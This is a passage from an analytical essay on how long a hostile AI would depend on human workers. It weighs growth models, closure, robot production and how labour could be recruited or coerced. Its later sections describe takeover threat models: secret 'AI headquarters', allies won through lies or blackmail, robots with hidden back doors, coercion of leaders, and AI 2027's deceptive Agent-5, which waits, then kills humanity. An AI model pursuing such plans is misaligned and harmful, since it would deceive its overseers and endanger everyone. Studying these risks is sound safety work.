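Depletion of most minerals would slow growth only a little. As miners use up the best ore, they have to dig and crush more rock for each tonne of metal. The average copper ore mined today contains about 0.5 per cent copper, down from about 2 per cent in 1900. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that an economy five times as large would mine ore containing about 0.25 per cent, which would require twice as much mining equipment per tonne of copper. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses, and iron is plentiful. Binder puts the total effect of mineral depletion at about 0.02 per year.

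Oil is scarcer, because people have already extracted about half of what they can recover, and building an economy four times as large would use up most of the rest. If oil and gas production needed five times as much equipment, growth would fall to 0.58 per year. Replacing fossil fuels altogether would slow it further, to 0.50 with nuclear power or 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, using projected 2030 costs. A commenter pointed out that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable solar supply, and Binder agreed, so 0.45 is too high for an economy that ran only on solar power.

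These limits would restrain a hostile AI system less than they would restrain a human government. There is enough coal for an economy many times today's size, and the main reason not to burn it is the damage to the climate. An AI system indifferent to that damage could keep burning coal until the heat interfered with its own machines.

### The first doubling

All of these rates describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The years needed to reach that mix matter more for how long AI systems would depend on people, because they would need one complete set of industries before they needed to expand it.

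The two-industry example shows why the first doubling is slow. Suppose the economy also has $300 million of machines that make consumer goods, and people insist on keeping these in working order. The total stock is $500 million, but only the original $200 million produces steel and machines. The factories still make $100 million of machines a year, and $50 million of these are now replacements. If all the additional machines go into steel and machine-making, the total stock takes 4.0 years to double to $1 billion. The second doubling takes 2.4 years and the third takes 2.0. Growth approaches the maximum rate of one doubling every 1.7 years as the consumer-goods industry becomes a smaller part of the economy.

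The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* does a similar calculation for 71 American industries, holding people's consumption at its present level. In this calculation, machinery and metal production double within months, because they are small today and the economy can invest heavily in them. Electricity grows most slowly, because the industry is already large and power stations need a lot of equipment relative to their output. Binder treats the output of utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size, because everything else needs energy.

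| Utility output compared with today | Years at present hours | Years around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.7 | 4.9 |

This table leaves out construction delays. With a half-year delay and half of output reinvested, plants running around the clock would take 4.3 years to double the electricity supply and another 2.3 years to double it again. With a one-year delay and 30 per cent reinvested, the first doubling would take almost seven years. Reinvesting more than about 70 per cent doesn't speed up growth further, because the industries that make equipment cannot expand any faster.

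The number of robots would grow faster than the electricity supply. In Binder's calculation, it passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth, if plants run around the clock. By the earlier rough estimate, it would take about 18 million robots working at human speed to replace the 50 million people on whom AI might now depend. On these assumptions, an economy could have enough robots for self-sufficiency about four years after AI became able to do all the work. That is longer than Cotra's lag of a couple of years between AI being able to run its own supply chain and actually running it, but far shorter than Lee's decades.

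A simpler calculation by Binder shows how little the starting investment matters. Suppose investors put a fraction *s* of the existing economy's yearly output into an automated sector that reinvests everything it makes and grows at a rate *g*. If *k* is the value of equipment needed per dollar of yearly output, the automated sector matches the existing economy after

*T* = (1/*g*) ln(1 + *gk*/*s*)

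years. Binder takes 13 per cent of output, roughly what Americans now invest in physical capital, as the upper limit for *s*, and gets about five years. Investing only 0.1 per cent lengthens this to about twelve. The investment is 130 times smaller but the wait is less than three times as long, because most of the growth comes from compounding. A company or a small country, perhaps one that an AI system had deceived or captured, could in principle start such a sector. It would be hard to hide for twelve years, and it would need to buy from the rest of the world at first.

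Binder also considers tearing down existing buildings and machines to reuse their components. Even recovering every component would bring the first doubling forward by only a few months. Much of what exists is housing, which is little use for making machines, and most of the rest supplies things people need. An AI system willing to reduce people's living standards could take over much more of it. It could also divert electricity from homes, so it might be less constrained by the four years a human society takes to double the electricity supply.

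Binder's starting assumptions could make growth look either too fast or too slow. He assumes that automation works well from the first day, which is optimistic, since builders and investors would need time to learn new methods. He also starts from today's economy, although firms would probably have built many more robots and power stations before AI could do every job. That investment would shorten the wait after full automation, which is another way most of the delay could pass before any conflict begins.

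### Changing the methods

So far, Binder has kept the production methods of 2017 and only replaced the workers with machines. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he lets the methods change but still uses no new technology. His central estimate of the growth rate then rises to between 1 and 2 per year, which means doubling every four to eight months.

He is most confident about removing what exists only for human workers, such as offices, driver's cabs, payroll departments and lunches. With detailed construction delays included, this raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 per year. He then adds three less certain changes. AI could manage every plant almost as well as the best ones. Firms could build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, because a machine built to last 30 years would stop being useful before it wore out if the economy grew a billionfold in that time. They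 could also use more labour and less machinery, since he expects robots and computing to cost about 8 per cent of a human wage. Together, these changes raise the rate to 1.28 per year.

Older methods could help for the same reason. A 1947 steel mill might use fifty workers where a 2017 mill uses five, but it needs less equipment per tonne of steel. Binder's imagined economy uses the best method for each of up to 97 goods, drawn from five different years between 1947 and 2017. With better management, no facilities for humans and less durable equipment, its growth rate reaches 1.69 to 1.84 per year.

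This calculation makes the result depend more on capable robots. A mill with ten times the workforce needs ten times as many robot hands, doing work that used to rely on people's skill and improvisation. If robot hands remain poor or wear out quickly, the older methods lose their advantage.

Construction delays also reduce growth more when the economy would otherwise grow faster. In a one-industry economy that would grow at a rate *r* without delays, a delay of *T* years reduces the growth rate to the *g* that solves *g* = *re*^(-*gT*). With *r* at 0.8 and a delay of two years, *g* is about 0.38. Doubling *r* to 1.6 raises *g* only to about 0.54. Binder assumes that AI would remove all regulatory delays and make construction everywhere as fast as the fastest on record. His highest growth rates depend on this assumption far more than his first estimate did.

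An engineer who commented on the post had made a cruder estimate of how long a machine shop would take to build a copy of itself. He also got a year for a shop with human staff, but only about five weeks for one that ran continuously with everything a fifth of the normal size. Many machines work faster when they are smaller, because their parts travel less far. He admits that ovens and electric motors are exceptions, and nobody has built such a shop.

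### Whether full automation would happen

None of these calculations gives a date for full automation. Binder acknowledges this, writing that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen, which he regards as a claim about technology rather than economics. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's podcast *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, thought Binder's work showed that an industrial explosion was possible but "very little about its likelihood". That criticism is fair, because someone who gives full automation a 5 per cent chance this century could accept every number in the tables.

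Economists who study the question tend to accept the conditional claim. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate under a wide range of assumptions, even if people still did all the research. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) is more guarded. It defines explosive growth as world output rising every year to at least 30 per cent above its previous peak, and concludes that high confidence in it is unwarranted, partly because economists would be using their models far outside the conditions in which they are known to work. Binder's central rate amounts to 120 per cent a year. His most cautious combination, 0.23, amounts to about 26 per cent a year, just short of the 30 per cent threshold.

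Binder's use of detailed physical data answers part of this criticism, since the recipes for steel and cement come from real plants. But nobody has observed an economy in which machinery makes up 17 per cent of output, or in which firms double their suppliers' capacity every year. Using coarser tables, Binder gets similar results for other countries: 0.39 per year for Germany, 0.50 for Japan, 0.54 for the United States and 0.68 for France. These results give some reassurance about the data, but they don't test the assumptions, which are the same for every country.

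Growth could be much slower if only some tasks were automated. Jones and Tonetti calculate that about 87 per cent of productivity growth in American private business from 1950 to 2023 would have disappeared if firms had kept improving their machines but never used them for new tasks. The tasks left to people would have held everything else back, even though machines improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people did. The finding supports sceptics who doubt that better AI alone is enough for rapid growth. It also supports Binder's view that growth would be much faster if firms kept automating more tasks. He thinks the economy could grow a great deal before a few remaining human tasks limited it.

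### Tyler Cowen's case for a slow take-off

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, expects AI to add about half a percentage point a year to economic growth, though he calls this very much a guess. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) says he is optimistic about the technology itself but doubts that the rest of society could use it quickly.

He starts from cost disease, the tendency of slow-improving services such as education and government to take a growing share of spending as other things get cheaper. These sectors adopt new technology slowly, which slows the whole economy. He adds that the people who remain in a process limit it more as AI improves. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number of new drugs still depends on how fast regulators approve them. In some kinds of teamwork the weakest member sets the pace, and he expects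 that member to be human.

Cowen also argues from history that new technologies usually spread more slowly than informed observers expect. Electricity arguably took up to forty years. American growth has stayed close to 2 per cent a year through enormous technical changes, though he says he cannot fully explain why. He adds that market prices in early 2025 did not suggest that investors expected a rapid transformation.

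Binder answers several of these points, though he does not mention Cowen. He accepts that human services will become relatively expensive but denies that this stops factories from building more factories. Slow research would not affect his calculation, because he assumes that no research happens. He thinks that the spread of AI workers would be more like the arrival of skilled labourers than like the spread of cars or trains, and that slow adoption would only delay the explosion. He argues that a few more years would be "a rounding error", because nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

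Much of the disagreement between Cowen and Binder arises because they measure different things. Cowen forecasts gross domestic product (GDP), which weights each good by its price, while Binder counts physical output. If manufactured goods became so cheap that they made up only 2 per cent of spending, doubling their output in a year would add only about 2 percentage points to measured growth. Official statistics might show a modest boom while the number of robots doubled every year. What an AI system could build or repair depends on physical output rather than GDP.

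The main disagreement is about adoption, and Binder's reply is less satisfactory here. A few years' delay may matter little to whether an industrial explosion ever happens, but this dispute is about how many years AI would need human labour. If factories took as long to adopt AI workers as they took to adopt electricity, people would remain necessary for decades after the first AI system could in principle replace them.

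Many of Cowen's obstacles also depend on human choices. Drug regulators, university committees and workers who dislike AI can slow adoption only while firms and governments have to respect them. An AI system that had already taken control could overrule them, though it would still need time to pour concrete or build a power station. His case therefore gives good reason to expect slow adoption before a takeover, as long as people keep making the decisions, but much less reason to expect it afterwards. His argument from 2 per cent growth has a similar weakness, because it relies on a period when nobody could manufacture workers.

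### Closure

Binder's calculation also assumes that the economy makes everything it needs, a property engineers call closure. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, a 1980 NASA summer study, examined closure in a design for a factory on the Moon. The factory would weigh about 100 tonnes and use lunar soil and sunlight to build a copy of itself in a year. Its designers considered whether it could make all of its own parts, collect enough energy to do so, and hold all the instructions it needed. They expected it might have to import a small share of its parts from Earth. Computer chips were among the most likely imports, because the equipment to make them would be so large and complex.

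If a self-reproducing system can make a share *c* of its own mass, each tonne of imported parts supports 1/(1 - *c*) tonnes of new machinery. With *c* at 96 per cent, each new 100-tonne lunar factory would need 4 tonnes of parts from Earth. Ten doublings would turn one factory into 1,024, and the 1,023 new ones would need about 4,100 tonnes of imports. With *c* at 99.9 per cent, they would need about 100 tonnes.

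Imports would have to double whenever the number of factories did. If Earth could send only 40 tonnes a year, a system with 96 per cent closure could add at most ten factories a year, however many it already had, so growth would no longer be exponential. If shipments stopped, the factories would start to break down once they had used up their spare parts.

Measuring closure by weight can be misleading, because the hardest parts to make are often very light. A 70-kilogram robot that can make all of its parts except 100 grams of chips is more than 99.8 per cent closed, but it cannot build a working copy of itself. But light parts are also easy to stockpile. An AI system with 1,000 tonnes of suitable chips in warehouses could build up to 10 million such robots, weighing 700,000 tonnes in total, before it needed a fab. Leftover GPUs could keep data centres running for years for the same reason.

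The world economy has complete closure, since everything in it comes from somewhere on Earth, but it relies on human workers. A single country usually lacks complete closure. The United States, for example, buys its EUV machines from the Netherlands, but *The AI Industrial Explosion* treats the country as a closed economy that could make every product it uses. The paper's 398 industry categories are also too broad to show whether a particular machine is missing. Its national growth rate of 0.79 is therefore best read as an estimate for a large trading bloc that has also automated all of its suppliers.

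A smaller automated base would have lower closure, because it could not contain every kind of specialised plant. The twelve-year calculation for a sector that starts with 0.1 per cent of the economy's output works only because the sector can buy what it lacks from everyone else. An AI system that built such a base could expand it quickly while trading with people, but would lose that growth if it killed them or they stopped selling to it. It could prepare by choosing designs that used fewer imported parts, even if those designs were heavier or slower, and by replacing the remaining imports with its own versions one at a time.

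## People working for an AI system

The main objection to the view that a takeover would be slow is that AI systems could take control first, use human labour for as long as they needed it, and replace it afterwards. If their automated industry still bought parts from people, killing those people would cut off its supplies, but the AI systems would not have to leave them in charge.

### Control before self-sufficiency

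Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, set out an early version of this objection in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes. He assumes AI systems that are only about as capable as people but very numerous. In his example, training the first such system takes 10³⁰ calculations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The computing power used for training could then run about 300 million copies for a year.

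Karnofsky accepts that people could switch off the servers, so he expects hostile AI systems to look for an "AI headquarters", a property where they could safely run servers and factories. Human allies could buy or rent it in their own names, so the authorities might struggle to detect the danger. The AI systems could win allies with profitable inventions, lies, blackmail, or a sincere promise to treat them well after the takeover. Other people could help without knowing it, for example by manufacturing robots with hidden back doors.

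A plan could not stay secret if many allies knew about it. Suppose each ally has a 1 per cent chance per year of exposing it. With ten allies, the plan has a 90 per cent chance of staying secret for a year (0.99¹⁰). With 100 allies the chance is 37 per cent, and with 1,000 it is almost zero. An AI system that needed thousands of workers before it was safe from shutdown would have to hide its aims from nearly all of them.

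The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith is more cautious about whether such plans would succeed. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he lists payment, promises, persuasion and coercion as ways for an AI system to obtain human labour, but stresses that seeking power is much easier than getting it. Manufacturing can require large, noticeable sites, and governments, companies and banks would be watching for trouble. He thinks people might well catch and correct many attempts, then tighten the rules after each one. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and a year later raised it to more than 10 per cent.

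Carlsmith's point about noticeable sites matters less if the AI system has nothing to hide. He says that it could gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as selling useful goods and services. A factory that makes popular products for a legal company would not alarm anyone, even if an AI system had chosen its location and hired its staff.

In *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares guess that AI could "productively piggyback on human infrastructure" until it had something better. It would use existing computers, take over existing industrial machines, and have existing robots build better robot factories. They point out that humans built an industrial civilisation from nothing, and a superintelligence would start with one already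 built.

That comparison is good evidence that an intelligent species can build up an industry, but it provides little evidence about speed, since humans took many thousands of years. The supplement also discusses only briefly the people who keep the machines working. An AI system that hacked into a mine's controls would still need somebody to repair the conveyor. To use human infrastructure, it would therefore need the workforce as well, and those workers would need some reason to cooperate.

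### The robot build-up in AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes in detail why people might work for an AI system. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose most advanced AI system secretly has its own goals. In October 2027 somebody leaks a memo about this to the press. A committee of company leaders and government officials votes 6 to 4 to keep using the system, partly because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The system then designs a successor, Agent-5, whose real goal is to make the world safe for the system that designed it.

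| Date in the scenario | What happens | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | Senior officials come to rely on Agent-5 for advice | Nearly all physical work |
| Second half of 2028 | The United States and China build special economic zones, which make a million robots a month by the end of the year | Build factories under Agent-5's instructions |
| Late 2029 | New zones open around the world | Supply a few niche goods, such as scrap |
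| Mid-2030 | The AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones kill the survivors | Nothing the AI needs |

People build robots for Agent-5 without being forced to. It convinces the American military that China is developing terrifying new weapons, while Chinese AI systems tell Beijing the same about the United States. Both governments waive regulations in the zones and let AI plan production. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs to AI move there for very high pay. Agent-5 directs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Some of the new factories make weapons or consumer goods, but most of the capacity goes into building more factories.

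According to AI 2027, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of controlling their future. They die about two and a half years after losing control, and the AI uses their labour for much of that time. In this scenario, the AI's dependence on people delays their extinction but not their loss of control.

The scenario also gives the AI a reason to wait. At the end of 2027 Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup, but people might still manage to shut it down. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explain in a note that Agent-5 cares far more about reliability than speed, because it would lose very little by starting to colonise space a few years later. It also makes a secret agreement with its main rival, the Chinese AI. Both choices raise *w*, the probability that it keeps its position through the years of waiting. In the earlier comparison,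 the risk of losing that position was the main weakness of waiting.

The scenario depends on Agent-5 being extremely good at politics and on people failing to act on several warnings. It is one imagined path, and Kokotajlo and Lifland say their median date for artificial general intelligence is somewhat later than the scenario's. It is useful here because no step in its robot build-up requires workers to act against their own immediate interests.

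### Whether factories could make a million robots a month

The scenario's figure of a million robots a month is hard to judge without knowing what counts as a robot. According to a note to the scenario's other ending, the robot count there covers all the new kinds. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that factories made about 33 million wheeled robots, most of them vacuum cleaners, and 16 million drones in 2025. That is already about four million a month, so the scenario's figure is impressive only if the new robots can do industrial work.

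In a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière ask a very similar question, though they do not discuss AI 2027. They suppose that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, creating almost unlimited demand for them. They think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They find 5 to 10 million plausible, and think more than 15 million would require unusually good luck.

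Denain and Rivière find that the tightest limit is the supply of precision reducers, gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a typical humanoid in their calculation uses six, so current output is enough for about 500,000 humanoids. Making 12 million would take 24 times as many reducers. Reducers are much easier to make than chips, and Denain and Rivière think output could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 after a surge in demand.

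Building a new robot factory could also take six to nine months in China. In most Western countries it takes two years or more, though converting a car plant there takes six to ten months. About half a year after the zones are set up, production in AI 2027 reaches a rate that Denain and Rivière would consider optimistic after three years.

Much of the difference comes from who is in charge. Denain and Rivière assume ordinary human managers and leave out robots that help build more robots. AI 2027 assumes that superintelligent systems convert factories about five times as fast as countries did in the Second World War. At five times the normal speed, three years of expansion would take about seven months, which is close to the scenario's pace. But a Chinese robot factory would then have to be ready in five to eight weeks.

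Kokotajlo and Lifland call the fivefold speed-up a reasonable guess but say they are very uncertain about it. They argue that AI systems could speak to every worker and supplier at once and track every part. They also mention, with "a massive grain of salt", a claim by Nvidia's chief executive that Elon Musk built a huge data centre in about a tenth of the usual time. Wartime records suggest that industry can grow rapidly, but not that it can grow five times faster still. Denain and Rivière report that annual growth in American fighter plane production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold, and that building a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing took four years.

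Another of the scenario's calculations is weaker because it leaves out suppliers. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that Tesla's Shanghai plant weighs well under a million tons and makes about 1.5 million tons of cars a year, so it produces its own weight in less than a year. They take this as a sign that a robot economy could reproduce itself that quickly. But the plant does not make its own steel, chips or machine tools, and the equipment that makes them would have to double too. Binder's tables include suppliers, so his doubling time of about a year is better support for the same conclusion.

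In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander contrasts the AI 2027 scenario, which he helped to write, with sceptical forecasts. Sceptics expect limited computing power to slow AI research, and factory construction and regulation to slow automation. If both constraints hold, AI would improve and spread through the economy gradually, taking decades to transform it. AI 2027 disputes the constraint on research, arguing that better algorithms let researchers do more with the same chips. On that view, superintelligent AI would arrive while people still did most physical work, and could itself direct the construction of factories.

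If production reached a million useful robots a month in 2031 instead of 2028, people would presumably live a few years longer, but they would still have lost control at the end of 2027. Doubts about reducers and factory construction therefore count against the scenario's date for extinction much more than against its date for disempowerment.

### Raising output with AI-directed labour

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI-directed labour to be the first stage of an industrial explosion, before factories can run without people. Workers would carry phones or other sensors with cameras and microphones. An AI system could watch what they did, tell them how to do it better, and use the records to improve the whole factory. It could also coordinate large projects by following everyone's progress and changing the plan as they went. Forethought estimates that all this might raise physical output about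 tenfold:

| Change | Increase in output |
|---|---|
| Average workers become about as productive as the best | about 2 times |
| Average firms become about as well run as the best | about 3 times |
| People who lose office jobs take up manual work | about 2 times |

These factors multiply to 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to about 10. For workers, they rely on studies showing that the best people in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. They put the output of the best firms at about three times the mean. They are uncertain about the size of each increase.

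The multiplication probably overstates the gain. Some leading firms are productive because they employ unusually good workers, so the calculation may count part of the same advantage twice. Others have better machines, which advice cannot provide. Extra labour also raises output less when the machinery stays the same. In the simple formula from the discussion of chip factories, output is *L*^α*K*^(1-α). If labour accounts for half of costs, α is 0.5. Doubling both the number of workers and the productivity of each quadruples effective labour, but with the same machinery it only doubles output (4^0.5 = 2). Multiplying by the threefold gain from better management gives a sixfold increase.

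Sixfold might be too low, because new workers could run the many factories that stand idle at night. But energy and materials would also limit a quick rise. Even in Binder's model of a fully automated economy, electricity supply took 2.4 to 4.3 years to double. So although a large increase in output from AI-directed labour seems quite plausible, a tenfold increase across the whole economy within a year or two doesn't seem plausible.

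Even a doubling of productivity would help an AI system make robots, because the same workforce could build factories and robot parts much faster. AI-directed labour requires only AI that can see what is happening and give good instructions, so companies could adopt it years before capable robots existed. Workers would have to learn to use it, though, and regulators might restrict it.

A technician who follows an AI system's instructions through an earpiece doesn't need to understand the machine, and recordings of experienced technicians would give the AI system much of what they know. The AI system would still need people for manual work, but each worker would be easier to replace.

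### Agents that already hire people

Some AI systems can already pay people to do physical tasks. In February 2026, the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can search through people's profiles and assign them work. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* reports that workers receive their pay in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies meant to keep a steady value.

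heise online's *Rent a human* reports that, by the company's own count, more than 500,000 people in over 100 countries have signed up to RentAHuman. There is much less evidence that they are finding work. A reporter for Ars Technica looked for jobs on the site for two days and earned nothing (*I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman and didn't make a single cent*, 2026). The Debrief describes an AI engineer who found a few legitimate tasks and a lot of spam.

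The founder's own figures support this. *RentAHuman*, a profile on the website of the start-up funder Y Combinator, reports Liteplo's claim that the site had 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly revenue within two weeks. That is four cents per user per month. Users may have earned more than that, since the revenue may be only the site's share of what customers paid, but the typical user evidently was not earning a living there.

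People also post many of the tasks themselves. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined 303 offers of work on RentAHuman and found that 99, about a third, had come through channels meant for software. That is only a rough guide to how many came from AI agents, because a person can write a simple program that posts a task, and an agent could use the ordinary website.

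Shops run by AI are a better test of whether a system can manage physical work over time. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock and set the prices, and employees of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, restocked the shelves at its request. The shop lost money. In January 2026 Cotra still listed running a profitable vending machine among the things that Claude Opus 4.5, then a leading model, could not do.

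These cases show that AI systems can easily find willing workers but have so far been poor employers. The main problem has been the AI systems' judgement, which has been improving quickly, rather than people's reluctance to take instructions from a machine. Ride-hailing drivers and warehouse workers have taken much of their daily direction from software for years, although human managers decide what the software is for. None of this is evidence that people would help an AI system they knew to be hostile.

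### How many people an AI system would need

The number of people AI depends on affects how a takeover might happen. In her debate with Lee, Cotra guessed that this number is in the tens of millions today, and she wanted forecasters to track whether it falls to a million, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. Once it reached thousands or hundreds, she said, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could keep the AI systems running after a takeover.

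Robot production alone might not take very many people. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would need about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the factories would take about 40,000 workers, and running them would take between 40,000 and 120,000, most without highly advanced skills. Some large carmakers employ more people than that. But the estimate leaves out the miners, steelworkers, chip makers and power-station staff who supply the factories, and they would make up most of the tens of millions of people Cotra refers to.

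Lee doubts that the total would ever fall to a few thousand, because the leftover tasks are so scattered. He thinks that even if AI made all the decisions and people only followed instructions, tens of millions of people would still be needed. Neither he nor Cotra has done a count, and his estimate depends on how many kinds of products the AI systems would use. A system that stopped making consumer goods and abandoned most of the grid could close many of the sites Lee has in mind, but it would still need metals, chemicals and spare parts from many places.

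It also matters whether an AI system would need particular people. Suppose it needed 5,000 workers and one person in a hundred would knowingly help it. If anyone could do the work by following instructions through an earpiece, the system could recruit all 5,000 from a city of 500,000 people. If the work required a skill that only 20,000 people in the world had, only 200 of them would help. An AI system that depended on a few thousand lithography engineers might therefore be in a weaker position than one that depended on a million unskilled labourers.

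Cotra's threshold applies mainly to an open conflict. Before that, an AI system could rely on tens of millions of people without persuading or threatening any of them, because they would be doing their jobs. The workers in AI 2027 know that an AI system is directing them, but they don't know what it plans to do with the robots. Cotra concludes that developers should not wait until AI is obviously self-sufficient to put safeguards in place.

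### Refusal, coercion and sabotage

People who knew that an AI system was hostile could refuse to work for it. The damage would depend on how long the AI system could manage without their work. A large power grid would probably fail within days if nobody ran or repaired it, so a strike by power workers would endanger the AI system almost at once. A strike in chip factories would stop the production of new chips, but existing ones would keep working for years. The AI system could use that time to train replacements, build robots or put pressure on the strikers, who would need food and wages much sooner than it needed new chips.

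There are relatively many power-station and line workers, and an AI system might find substitutes and guide them through the work. Chip-making specialists are few and hard to replace, but the effects of losing them would take longer to appear.

An AI system might try to force people to work. AI Impacts noted that it would be difficult to control specialists in many countries at once. Coerced specialists could also do bad work deliberately. A technician in a chip factory could ruin a large share of the processors by letting in a little contamination, and finding the cause might take months, since even honest engineers struggle to trace defects.

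Governments have run large industries with forced labour. In 1944, German factories, mines and farms used more than seven million foreign workers and prisoners of war, most of them there by force. Sabotage and poor health lowered their output, but the war economy kept going. Germany had soldiers, police and guards to enforce its orders, and an AI system would need people or robots to do the same.

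An AI system might get human workers by coercing only a few people. Karnofsky suggests that AI systems could threaten political leaders, or the heads of companies that run large numbers of AI systems. These people have employees, police forces and armies who normally follow their orders. If an AI system controlled a president and several chief executives, most workers would keep getting instructions from their usual managers and pay from their usual employers. The AI system would have to coerce specialists directly only if they discovered it was in charge and decided to stop working.

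Directing people's work would also make it easier for an AI system to coerce them. A system that had watched thousands of technicians replace a seal could spot one who did it badly on purpose, or give the job to somebody else. It would be less able to detect sabotage in rare repairs, because it would have few recordings to compare. Specialists whose work AI understood least would therefore have the most power to resist, but commercial automation would steadily reduce their number.

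### How the power to refuse fades

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that ordinary people have influence over governments and companies partly because those institutions need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces human labour, a government could get its revenue from AI companies and keep order with machines, so it would have less reason to listen to its citizens. This could happen through many separate decisions to use whatever is cheaper or works better, without a coup or a hostile AI system.

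The earlier calculation for leftover tasks also shows how quickly strikes could lose their power. While people do all the work, any strike lowers output. Once machines do half of it, half the workers can strike without output falling below its pre-automation level. Once machines do 95 per cent, 95 per cent of the workers can strike, if those who remain have the right skills. Growth would restore some of the workers' power, at least until machines took over more of the remaining tasks.

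People may also come to depend on AI while it still depends on them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that an organisation may keep the legal authority and the physical means to switch off a system but have no workable way to operate without it. If AI systems ran hospitals, payments and food distribution, strikers who cut off the systems' electricity would hurt themselves and their families within days. The article is a conceptual analysis without data, but firms that cannot do business when their computers fail already face this problem.

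Sienicki and Sienicki recommend keeping independent backup systems, people who still know how to do the work, and plans that staff have practised. These would make a refusal less harmful to the public and so more credible. They would also cost money even in years when nothing went wrong, and a company competing on price would be tempted to do without them.

Workers would have the most power to stop a hostile AI system early on, while industry still needed nearly all of them, but they would probably have the least reason to think it hostile then. AI 2027 describes an AI that behaves well for years, pays generously and cures most diseases, so that people trust it more each week. The AI gives workers no clear reason to refuse to work for it until it no longer needs them.

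## Biological and molecular manufacturing

An AI system would need far fewer workers if it could replace mines, factories and robots with very small machines that copy themselves. Some writers on AI risk think a highly capable system could build such machines, either by redesigning living cells or by assembling materials atom by atom. The system could then skip most of the slow work of building robots, chip factories and power stations.

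### Drexler's assemblers

In 1986 the American engineer Eric Drexler described an "assembler", a microscopic device with a robot arm that would bond atoms together in the order given by an instruction tape. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes his estimate of how fast it could multiply. Drexler assumed that a complete copier, including a simple computer, would contain a billion atoms and place a million atoms a second. It would then copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about as fast as a bacterium in good conditions. In ten hours, after 36 doublings, one copier would become more than 68 billion.

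If the atoms were mostly carbon, those 68 billion copiers would together weigh about a milligram. After about eight more hours of copying, the total would reach a tonne.

Like the miniature machine shop described earlier, assemblers would be fast because their parts travel short distances. An arm of length *L* whose tip moves at speed *v* takes roughly *L*/*v* seconds per stroke, so an arm a million times shorter can make a million times as many strokes per second at the same tip speed. Each stroke moves less material, but far more arms fit into the same space. According to Freitas and Merkle, Drexler argued in a 2003 debate with the chemist Richard Smalley that output per kilogram of machinery would therefore rise by the same factor of a million.

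Drexler's 1992 book *Nanosystems* described a factory, rather than a free-floating replicator, that would weigh about a kilogram and turn dissolved organic molecules into about a kilogram of products an hour. Each of its ten stages would use larger machines to join the parts from the stage before. Freitas and Merkle note that such a factory could copy itself in about an hour if it could make all its own components. It would still need electricity and cooling, as the Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* points out, so it would not by itself free an AI system from needing a power supply.

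The economist Robin Hanson writes in *My Critique Of Drexler*, on Overcoming Bias, that little in *Nanosystems* is likely to be very wrong. But a design can be consistent with physics without anyone knowing how to build it, and most of the dispute is about how long it would take to learn how.

### Yudkowsky's shortcut and Cotra's second branch

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that AI would not need human industry for long, because a sufficiently intelligent system could become independent of human infrastructure without much difficulty. His example is nanotechnology. The system would start with biological molecules and persuade or pay an unwitting person to do the first laboratory step. The resulting machines would build sturdier ones, which would copy themselves using sunlight and common elements from the air. He presents this as a minimum, since a superintelligent system might find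 a better method.

Cotra is more cautious. In her January post for Planned Obsolescence, she imagined AI systems eventually running inside microscopic machines that copy themselves within hours, but only after a long period of growth and new science. In her debate with Lee, she said that such machines might arrive before AI systems had enough robots to be self-sufficient, and she found it hard to give this a very low probability. Lee agreed that enough capable AI systems would probably find a way, but thought it might require a new kind of technology that took decades to develop.

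Cotra's remark expresses uncertainty and is not evidence that the machines are feasible. It still weakens long forecasts like Lee's, because doubts about robot hands and motors are not enough to support them. A forecaster who expects AI to need people for fifty years must also be confident that very capable systems could not find a shortcut through such machines.

### How fast living things copy themselves

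Living cells are the best evidence that small self-copying machines are possible. They build themselves from common elements at ordinary temperatures, and many run on sunlight. Forethought treats nanotechnology as the last stage of an industrial explosion, after automated factories, and uses living things to estimate how fast self-copying could become.

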